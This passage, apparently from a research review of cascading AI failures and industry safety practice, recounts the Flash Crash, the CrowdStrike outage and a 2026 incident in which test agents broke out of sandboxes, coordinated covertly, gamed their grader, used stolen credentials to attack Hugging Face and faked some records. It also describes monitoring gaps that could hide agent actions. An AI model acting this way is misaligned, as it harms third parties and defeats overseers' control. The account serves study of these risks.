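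Comparisons within an experiment are more likely to carry over to real systems than the rates themselves, because the same artificial rules apply to both sides. Enforceable commitments reduced bank runs in both good and bad simulated economies. But the best kind of commitment differed between banks and borrowers, so a regulator would still have to test an arrangement on a close copy of the system it was meant for.

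Models may also behave differently if they can tell that nothing is at stake. FRAIL's prompt for the bank run begins with a statement that the agent is simulating a depositor, and a crisis between "State A" and "State B" is easy to recognise as a game. The nuclear results would exaggerate the danger if models are more willing to launch missiles in what looks like fiction, or understate it if models are more careful when they detect a test. None of these studies measured which happens. Researchers could present the same decisions as routine work, with realistic account names, documents and news, and see whether the failure rate changes.

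## Records of real failures that spread

Records of real failures include the people and rules that simulations leave out, but each describes a single event that nobody can rerun with one thing changed. The 2010 Flash Crash in the American stock market and the 2024 CrowdStrike outage spread through ordinary software. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company, Hugging Face.

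### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

In September 2010, the American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published a joint report on the crash. Traders were already nervous about Greek debt on the day of the crash, and by half past two the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%. The regulators found that offers to buy E-Mini futures, contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index, had fallen from about $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion, so the market could absorb less selling than usual.

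At 2:32 pm a large investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Earlier that year, the firm had taken more than five hours to make a sale of this size, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time. This sale took about 20 minutes.

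The program treated high volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. But much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. These firms were passing the contracts back and forth. In one 14-second stretch, they traded over 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more. Their trading raised the volume, and the program sold faster in response.

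The fall then spread to individual shares. Many firms had set their systems to pause when prices moved abnormally, which was prudent for each firm but removed buyers when they were most needed. For some orders, the only quotes left were placeholders that nobody had expected to use, so some shares traded for as little as one cent or as much as $100,000.

At 2:45:28 pm the futures exchange automatically stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to recover. Most shares were back near their earlier prices by about 3 pm. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those before the crash. People who had sold at a smaller discount bore their losses.

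Researchers still disagree about the causes. The futures exchange objected that the firm's sales were a small part of the day's trading. Prosecutors later accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of pushing prices down with large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to this practice in 2016, but how much he contributed to the crash is disputed. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) found in *The Flash Crash* that the high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. If that is right, behaviour that had been harmless on the previous three days helped to spread the crash.

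When individual firms paused trading, buyers left while sellers stayed, but when the exchange paused it, everyone stopped at once and had time to notice that prices were too low. Even pauses imposed by exchanges can do harm if they cover only part of a market. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, and traders struggled to price funds whose component shares had stopped trading.

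### The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software to large organisations. On Windows computers, part of the software runs in the core of the operating system, where it can catch attacks that other programs would miss, but an error there can crash the whole machine. The company regularly sent out small files describing new threats. Customers could delay new versions of the program itself, but these files went to everyone at once.

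At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file. According to the company's analysis, the file required the program to examine 21 pieces of information when it had only 20. In trying to read the missing one, the program read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking software was built on the same wrong assumption, so it approved the file. The mismatch had existed for months, but no earlier file had used the twenty-first item.

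The first stage was a shared fault rather than a cascade, because no computer passed it to another. Microsoft estimated that the fault affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But many of those devices belonged to organisations that millions of people depend on, and the damage spread from those organisations through ordinary connections.

Airlines around the world cancelled more than 5,000 flights that day. Most recovered quickly, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 over five days because its crew-assignment software could not catch up with the backlog. Many English family doctors lost access to appointments and records and went back to paper. Some banks had trouble with logins and payments, though the main stock exchanges kept trading. Tully and colleagues (2025) scanned American hospital networks from outside and found signs of disruption at 759 hospitals, about a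 third of those they measured. CrowdStrike disputes the study, which did not confirm that the affected networks used the company's software.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but most of the crashed computers could not stay on long enough to download a fix. Technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the file, often after typing in a long recovery key. CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of the affected systems were running again by 25 July and about 99% by 29 July. The insurance analyst Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Delta put its own losses at about $500 million.

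### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can break into software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, but they could all use one internal service that supplied software packages.

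Agents had been misusing that service for weeks. During training in May, one left a note there asking others for a missing file, and agents later used the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. OpenAI's technical report adds that on 27 June a security alert led staff to agents exchanging messages in an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop.

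On 4 July the agents' heavy use made the service fail. Staff found that agents had taken control of it, so they rebuilt it and closed the route they knew about, which also erased the messages. Tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for this response did not realise that a message board had existed or what it meant.

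Some ExploitGym tasks were faulty and had no valid solution. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Late on 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task posted a request for help on a message board, and within hours more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board by 13 July, out of tens of thousands in the test, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

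The agents soon found a shortcut to the answers, but they expected the program marking the test to also check how they had reached them. They sought data on Hugging Face that would show how the marking worked. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the shortcut would have earned full marks without the attack.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials left exposed on the internet. The next morning, agents also gained access to files on the company's servers. Until then, about a fifth of the agents on the board had been taking part in the attack, but the share quickly rose to over 90%. About 700 agents joined in all, well below 1,200 because many agents were active on the board at other times. Some agents took on the job of coordinating the rest. The agents gained high-level access to several groups of Hugging Face servers within 13 hours of first running their own commands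 on one.

About 95% of the agents were copies of one experimental model, and most of the others were GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood very terse messages at once, and suggest this may be because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. A shared model may therefore have helped the attack spread to more agents. Agents also weakened each other's caution. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few agents refused to take part and called the activity unethical.

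The attack lost most of its force at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when many agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process stopped them, but nobody has identified it. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

OpenAI still did not know that its agents were responsible, and the agents went on to attack OpenAI's own research systems until an alert on 19 July. The next day, OpenAI staff contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials they had found. Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials from its investigation, and the companies realised they were probably dealing with the same event. OpenAI stopped the tests and disabled the agents' channels, but it did not find and shut down the last active version of the experimental model's family until 29 July.

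Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached some internal datasets and credentials, but that the company found no tampering with public models. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that when OpenAI's role became public, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. According to the article, questions about liability and disclosure were expected to follow. The disruption at OpenAI outlasted the attack, as the company had paused part of its training and some research was only slowly resuming in late August.

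### How far it was misalignment

The agents' conduct fits the definition of misalignment because they pursued goals that OpenAI did not intend. Many recognised that the attack lay outside their task and joined anyway. They don't seem to have been trying to do damage. Fortune (2026) reports that an employee who helped write Hugging Face's own account said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents were trying to pass a test, and they treated the limits around it as obstacles.

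OpenAI had partly trained them to behave this way. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program instead broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more common during at least one of the training runs behind the experimental model. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together using an approved tool, and it believes they extended the habit to unapproved channels.

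OpenAI's failures determined how far the behaviour could go. It had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but that system has since been improved, and the people who checked it already knew what to look for. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software around its public products can make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. This suggests that the model's tendencies were not fixed and that the test conditions brought them out.

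Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses the signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. People at the company had seen the message board in May and again in June, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about it. They correctly fixed the problem they understood, then restarted the tests with a similar route still open.

The attack required both misaligned agents and mistakes by the organisation. Well-behaved agents would have reported that their tasks were impossible, and better monitoring would probably have caught badly behaved ones before they reached another company. The attack was not a structural failure in Shah and colleagues' strict sense, because one company could have prevented it by acting differently. Competition may have encouraged OpenAI to restart so soon, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the company's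 safeguards or response, so their findings don't show whether it did.

The evidence has other limits. OpenAI wrote the technical report about itself. Wijk and colleagues were independent and unpaid, but they had only six days on site, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from what they published. They say they disclosed any removals that were important to their conclusions.

### What stopped the damage

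| | Flash Crash | CrowdStrike | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| What spread | Selling, then the withdrawal of buyers | A faulty file, then delays and closures | Messages, stolen access and a shared goal |
| First effective stop | Five-second pause, 13 minutes after the sale began | File withdrawn after 78 minutes | Many agents stopped on the fourth day, cause unknown |
| Who or what did the repair | Traders and their systems | Technicians, mostly machine by machine | Security staff with AI tools |
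| Time to recover | About 15 minutes | About 10 days for 99% of machines | Weeks for OpenAI's research |

In the branching model, a halt reduces the number of further failures that each failure causes, and it has to come before the cascade is over. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. That would have been fast enough against an attack that took days to build up, but in the Flash Crash prices collapsed and recovered in about 30 minutes, so a market needs an automatic halt.

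An automatic trading halt shouldn't have to wait for an AI model. In Wang and Saxena's simulation of a crash the size of the one in 2010, 400 AI agents that sold when prices fell deepened the drop from 9.2% to 17.3%. Automatic halts and loss limits outside the model removed this effect. Yet none of the 15 published designs for trading agents that they reviewed described a halt that works without the model, and none of the seven with public code enforced position limits or automatic loss limits outside the model. These are academic designs, and trading firms may have better controls.

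The CrowdStrike repair depended on having enough people. If each of the 8.5 million machines had needed ten minutes of one person's time, 30,000 people would have needed about six eight-hour days to fix them all. The true figure was lower, since some machines recovered after repeated restarts and companies could repair some of their cloud machines in bulk. But an organisation that had replaced most of its technicians with AI would have struggled, because software can't type a recovery key into a computer that won't start, and the AI itself might have been running on crashed machines. Similarly, doctors could go back to paper only because staff still knew how to work that way and someone had kept the forms.

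The Hugging Face incident offers the best evidence on using AI for repair, because AI did part of the work. Hugging Face used language models to spot the intrusion and then to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which it says took hours instead of days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the analysis because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. If it had relied on the commercial models alone, its repair tools would have failed during the incident.

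In the later investigation, Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, including one that left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. They also often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record they were reading. The investigators did not catch them lying but were not confident that they would have. About 7% of the records contained places where agents had faked what they did, though all the fakes the investigators found were small tests.

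AI could therefore make repair much faster and still leave an institution worse protected. The danger is greatest if the repair system fails for the same reason as the system it repairs, or if nobody can tell whether the repair has worked. A company could reduce the first risk by keeping a different model on separate machines, and the second by having people practise a full restart without AI. Relying on people doesn't guarantee a safe recovery either, since people restarted OpenAI's tests on 7 July.

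### Failures that never became cases

These three failures are well documented because they became large. Most faults stop at the first machine or trading desk, and few people write reports about them. Suppose 1,000 serious faults occur in a year and 10 spread widely. If investigators publish reports on all 10 but on only 20 of the others, a third of the published cases will have spread, although the true share is 1%.

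Agents at OpenAI reached the internet without permission in May and took over an internal service in June. Outsiders learned the details because the Hugging Face attack in July led to an investigation. Without that investigation, these events might have remained private, along with similar ones at other companies.

Studying only failures that spread also hides some of the best protections. A good check keeps a faulty file from reaching customers, and a halt that works early prevents a crash. Cases that grew large mostly show what stops a failure late, after the early defences have failed. To learn what stops failures early, researchers would need records of minor faults and near misses, such as the confidential reports that American pilots have sent to a NASA-run system since 1976.

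The bias is reversed for the worst outcomes, because a cascade that destroyed the surrounding institutions might leave nobody to investigate it. Those institutions survived all three failures. The fact that past cascades stopped is therefore weak evidence that the next one will, especially since the investigators of the most recent one can't say why so many of the attacking agents suddenly stopped.

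## What companies, users and institutions are doing now

The routine behavior of companies and users, which accident records leave out, can help test whether competition erodes safety and whether decisions are moving from people to AI. Much of this evidence comes from the AI companies themselves, and it shows what changed more reliably than why.

### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional pledge.

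Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It found its capability thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Governments had moved slowly, and politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build alone. RAND describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

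Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not yet happened, so it gave up the pledge because of pressure it expected, which is close to what the race models predict. The argument may be sound, but every company in a race can make it at the same time.

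The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If it has a significant lead, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies when several companies are nearly level and even one of them is careless, which is when the pressure to cut safety is greatest.

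Anthropic has replaced its old pledge with published safety goals and grades its own progress toward them. It also promises a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. Outsiders learn more than before, but the company has more freedom to continue its work.

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post giving a personal view from inside the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions included a warning that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. So the old pledge was weaker than many readers thought. But it was meant to influence rivals and governments as well as Anthropic's own staff, and it could do that only as far as they believed it.

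There is also evidence that competition can spread precautions. Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

### The pauses of summer 2026

Less than six months after Anthropic withdrew its pledge, its main rival, OpenAI, announced on 7 August that it would delay work on Astra, an upcoming model that might have critical hacking abilities, until it had the right safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's own safety framework required the delay, and this may have been the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber risk.

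The attack on Hugging Face in July had already led OpenAI to stop some research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. But smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

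OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, its *Path to Astra* (2026) rated Astra's hacking ability as critical but its safeguards as sufficient for release. The company based this judgment partly on a test with traps modelled on the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, targeted the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. The company designed the test, ran it and decided what result was good enough.

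In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company had also dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. Training resumed on 1 October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026). Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research reported that an earlier review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes.

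Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic was still insisting that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. But on 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models after its own models broke into real systems during tests. It had also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

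It took some of its most disruptive precautions before those incidents were known. In February it discarded three days of training after a model showed signs of gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and temporarily stopped developing most new features. No public scandal forced these decisions, so they are better evidence against the erosion claim than the pauses that followed.

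However, the same disclosure reports that by spring, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than its systems could check them, and that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic doesn't blame competition for this, but it is what one would expect when a company moves faster than caution allows. In a later assessment, Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment as severe as the incidents did.

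### Calls for a common pace

Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, which means putting safety before speed when they conflict, from pacing across the field, which needs coordination that others can verify. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing across the field in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, then coordination across the industry, then global cooperation. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (ANI, 2026) reports that Anthropic unilaterally committed to the evaluators and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

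In its policy, Anthropic promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors are careful. Companies can rarely get such evidence about their rivals today, but evaluators with access to several companies could provide it.

On 29 September six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). It doesn't limit how fast the companies may develop AI. In Gan's race model, such promises don't slow the race.

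### How to tell erosion from revision

Never revising safety rules would also be careless, because the technology changes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through four more versions between April and July, but the number of versions doesn't show whether the safety standard fell.

Anthropic changed its policy when its models were approaching some of the old thresholds and before the strictest requirements took effect. That timing doesn't show why it made the change either, because a company would do the same whether it wanted to escape its promises or had honestly concluded it couldn't keep them.

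A better test of a company's reasons is how it responds to its rivals. If Anthropic withdrew its pledge only because it couldn't act alone, it should accept a firm limit once competitors accept the same one and outsiders can verify compliance. If it refused for some new reason, its original explanation would look like an excuse.

Researchers could also track the safeguards for a single capability, such as helping an amateur make a known biological weapon. They could compare what each company required in 2024 before releasing a model with that capability to what it requires in 2026 and 2028. Weaker safeguards would be evidence of erosion, unless the company had learned that the danger was smaller than it thought. Changes that only improved the wording would be ordinary revision.

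A pause is stronger evidence that safety can survive competition when the company gives up more by pausing. Stopping for two weeks after an embarrassing failure may protect a company's reputation, and Axios notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Holding back a finished model for months while a rival sold an equivalent one would be much stronger evidence. The nearest case so far is GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned product that OpenAI shelved, but it is too recent to show how long the restraint will last.

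On this record, competition has led at least one company to weaken its promises, but it hasn't stopped the companies from taking expensive precautions.

### How much work AI does

Anthropic reports that Claude's share of the company's work has risen very quickly. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), it reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its products and systems in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The second estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

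Neither figure measures who decides. An engineer who sets the task, reads the result and can reject it still makes the decision, but one who approves changes too long to read makes it only formally. Boudreaux proposed measuring how often people overrule AI and how much time they have to decide, which would help to tell these cases apart.

Use of AI is spreading much more slowly among ordinary firms. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites US Census surveys in which the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, the share would take more than four and a half years to reach 50%, though this is only a rough guide because new technologies rarely spread at a constant rate. The share is also a poor measure of how extensively firms use AI, because a shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements counts the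 same as a bank that automates its lending.

### What people hand over in conversation

The most direct evidence on individuals comes from *Who's in Charge?*, which examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It counts people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, if someone who cares about a forest asks an AI to write a public comment on a plan to clear it, and sends the comment even though it misstates their position, their action doesn't fit their values, even if they understood the plan.

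Researchers can't see a user's true values in a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for such harm. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, including purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test because random ratings would pass about 63% of the time.

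Anthropic gives the rates in plain figures.

| What the AI might distort | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 60 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 70 |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 47 |

In a severe case, the AI might confirm a user's belief that the government is stalking them, or a user might let it make many decisions across their life. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. In 0.048% of all conversations, there were signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief and acted on it, and in 0.018% there were signs that a user had acted against their own values. Both figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret following the AI's advice may not return to say so.

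The rates per conversation are low, but if the risk were spread evenly, someone who had 300 conversations a year would have about a 21% chance of at least one with severe potential to distort their beliefs. The risk is almost certainly uneven, since the rates rise sharply among vulnerable or dependent users. The study didn't follow individuals over time, so it doesn't show how many people are affected.

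Users mostly asked for this help. They asked whether they were in the wrong or what to write to a partner, and they rarely pushed back on the answer. They also gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to others. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, but users who had adopted false beliefs stayed satisfied. This supports one step in Davidson's scenario of mildly misaligned AI, in which customers come to prefer systems that flatter them. Companies could make the problem worse by training their models on such ratings without correction.

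Moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate sample of over 500,000 rated conversations. The cause is unclear. For instance, fewer people may send ratings to complain about simple mistakes as models make fewer of them, so emotional conversations would make up more of the sample even if nothing else had changed.

The study also leaves out much of what writers on gradual disempowerment fear. It doesn't count the loss of a skill as disempowering unless the person needs that skill to understand the world or act on their values, so an office could hand all its programming to AI without raising these rates. Anthropic acknowledges that the usage studies AI companies publish often answer the companies' own questions, and it has let three outside institutions design studies of its data.

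### Whether AI's errors reach human forecasters

If people adopt AI's judgements, they may also adopt its mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for evidence of this on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. He first gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions that had already been settled. The error on each was the model's probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research. By the usual formula, three equally accurate models with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

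But the correlation exaggerates how much the models have in common, because both models' errors are measured against the same outcomes. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any information. Like the other measures of agreement between models, the correlation can't show how much of the agreement comes from shared training.

Spiro then examined 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's estimates moved towards the models' answers, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once he allowed for the crowd also moving towards the truth, as it should when news arrives. His central estimate is that a model 20 points above the crowd would have raised the crowd's estimate by about half a point, with a 95% confidence interval that extends up to 1.5 points.

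This is weak evidence that people resist AI's errors. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one he estimated. The "after" estimates begin in February 2023, when few forecasters can have relied on AI, and the three models he used came out later. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them. We can infer almost nothing from this result about an ordinary office in 2026, where the AI may well know more than the person using it.

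Another of Spiro's comparisons suggests that people's biases may have shaped those of the models. Before ChatGPT, the crowd's biases across five subjects closely resembled the models' biases, perhaps because the models had learned from what people wrote. Five subjects are too few to be sure. If he is right, a person who asks an AI for a second opinion may get a common human mistake, stated more confidently.

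### Whether slow adoption leaves time

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue more optimistically that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. After a method is invented, companies have to build products from it and people have to change how they work, which happens most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electric power because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain staff. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing part of human work to consist of supervising AI, and they point out that regulators have dealt with races to the bottom on safety in many earlier industries. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

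The Census figures fit this view well, as does the distinction between how many people use AI and how much they use it. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. At that pace, hospitals and public offices would have years to decide which skills to preserve and which decisions to keep making themselves.

Anthropic's figures for its own research don't refute the argument, because programming is unusually easy to automate. Programmers can test code in seconds and rarely need a regulator's permission to change how they work. But AI companies have more influence than their size suggests, because everyone else uses their systems at work. If people stop understanding how those systems are built, slow adoption elsewhere won't restore that understanding. Individuals can also move faster than institutions, since they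 don't need anyone's approval to ask a chatbot about a decision such as whether to leave a marriage.

Slow adoption gives less protection against failures that start inside an AI company. OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face even though it hadn't adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger for the erosion of decisions in ordinary institutions than for cascading failures. Even in those institutions, the benefit depends on what people do with the extra years, and surveys of only whether firms use AI don't show whether staff still check the decisions.

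## Expert surveys on these risks

Researchers can't determine how likely an existential catastrophe is from records or experiments, so they have asked experts to estimate it. The answers are opinions, but they show how seriously experts take structural risks and help to test the common claim in this literature that researchers neglect these risks in favour of AI takeover.

### What safety researchers thought in 2020

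Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, report a survey from August 2020. They wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, then divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option:

- A single hostile superintelligence takes over.
- Several AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, escape human control.
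- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some influence over the future.
- Developments in AI worsen a war between people, and the war causes the catastrophe.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for "other". Researchers can disagree strongly even when the medians are similar, so these figures don't show that each researcher thought the five scenarios about equally likely. For example, if three researchers each put 80% on a different one of three scenarios and 10% on each of the other two, the median for every scenario is 10%.

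The real answers also varied widely. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10% or less each. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6.

The lost-influence and war scenarios come closest to structural risk. Respondents gave each an average probability of between 15% and 18%, so together the two received roughly a third of the total. But the lost-influence scenario also involves AI systems with the wrong goals, and Clarke and colleagues group it with the two takeover scenarios. The median respondent gave those three scenarios a combined 50%. The share that goes to structural risk therefore depends on whether the lost-influence scenario is counted as structural.

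The "other" option is hard to interpret. Some respondents described what they had in mind, and most of those scenarios had no public write-up at the time. Some respondents may have been thinking of something like Critch's Production Web or the scenarios in the papers on gradual disempowerment and accumulative risk, which all came out later, but the published summary doesn't include a count.

The definition of a catastrophe "due to AI" was also very broad, covering any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A commenter pointed out that this would include a nuclear war that a well-designed AI could have prevented if someone had built it in time. Clarke and colleagues replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have said so in the instructions. They also acknowledged problems with treating the scenarios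 as mutually exclusive, and advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

### A later survey that separates the risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. The rounds ran from September to November 2025. Experts estimated the severity of a risk only if they claimed expertise in it.

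Their list separates competition, concentrated power and loss of human agency from misalignment and misuse. It also includes "multi-agent risks", which cover cascading failures among AI systems. The table compares some of the results. "Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception or hacking that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident.

| Risk | Experts in it | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, current practices | Chance with pragmatic measures |
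|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21% | 12% |
| Concentrated power | 80 | 18% | 11% |
| Competition | 68 | 17% | 7% |
| Misalignment | 125 | 17% | 9% |

The panel therefore thought competition and concentrated power were about as dangerous as misalignment. The exact ranking means little because the margins of error are wide. The 95% confidence interval for competition, for example, runs from 12% to 22%.

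An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy, so none of these figures is a probability of existential catastrophe. The world would recover from a $100 billion loss, even though that is nearly twenty times what Parametrix estimated the CrowdStrike outage cost the largest American companies.

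The estimate for competition falls by more than half when experts assume pragmatic measures, meaning that governments and companies are making cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. But competition is one of the main reasons they might not make those efforts, so the question assumed that part of the problem was already solved. Saeri and colleagues described the measures briefly, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

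### Why the percentages should not be added

The five probabilities under current practices add up to 95%, but this total is not the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, because the risks overlap and the same catastrophe can count in several rows.

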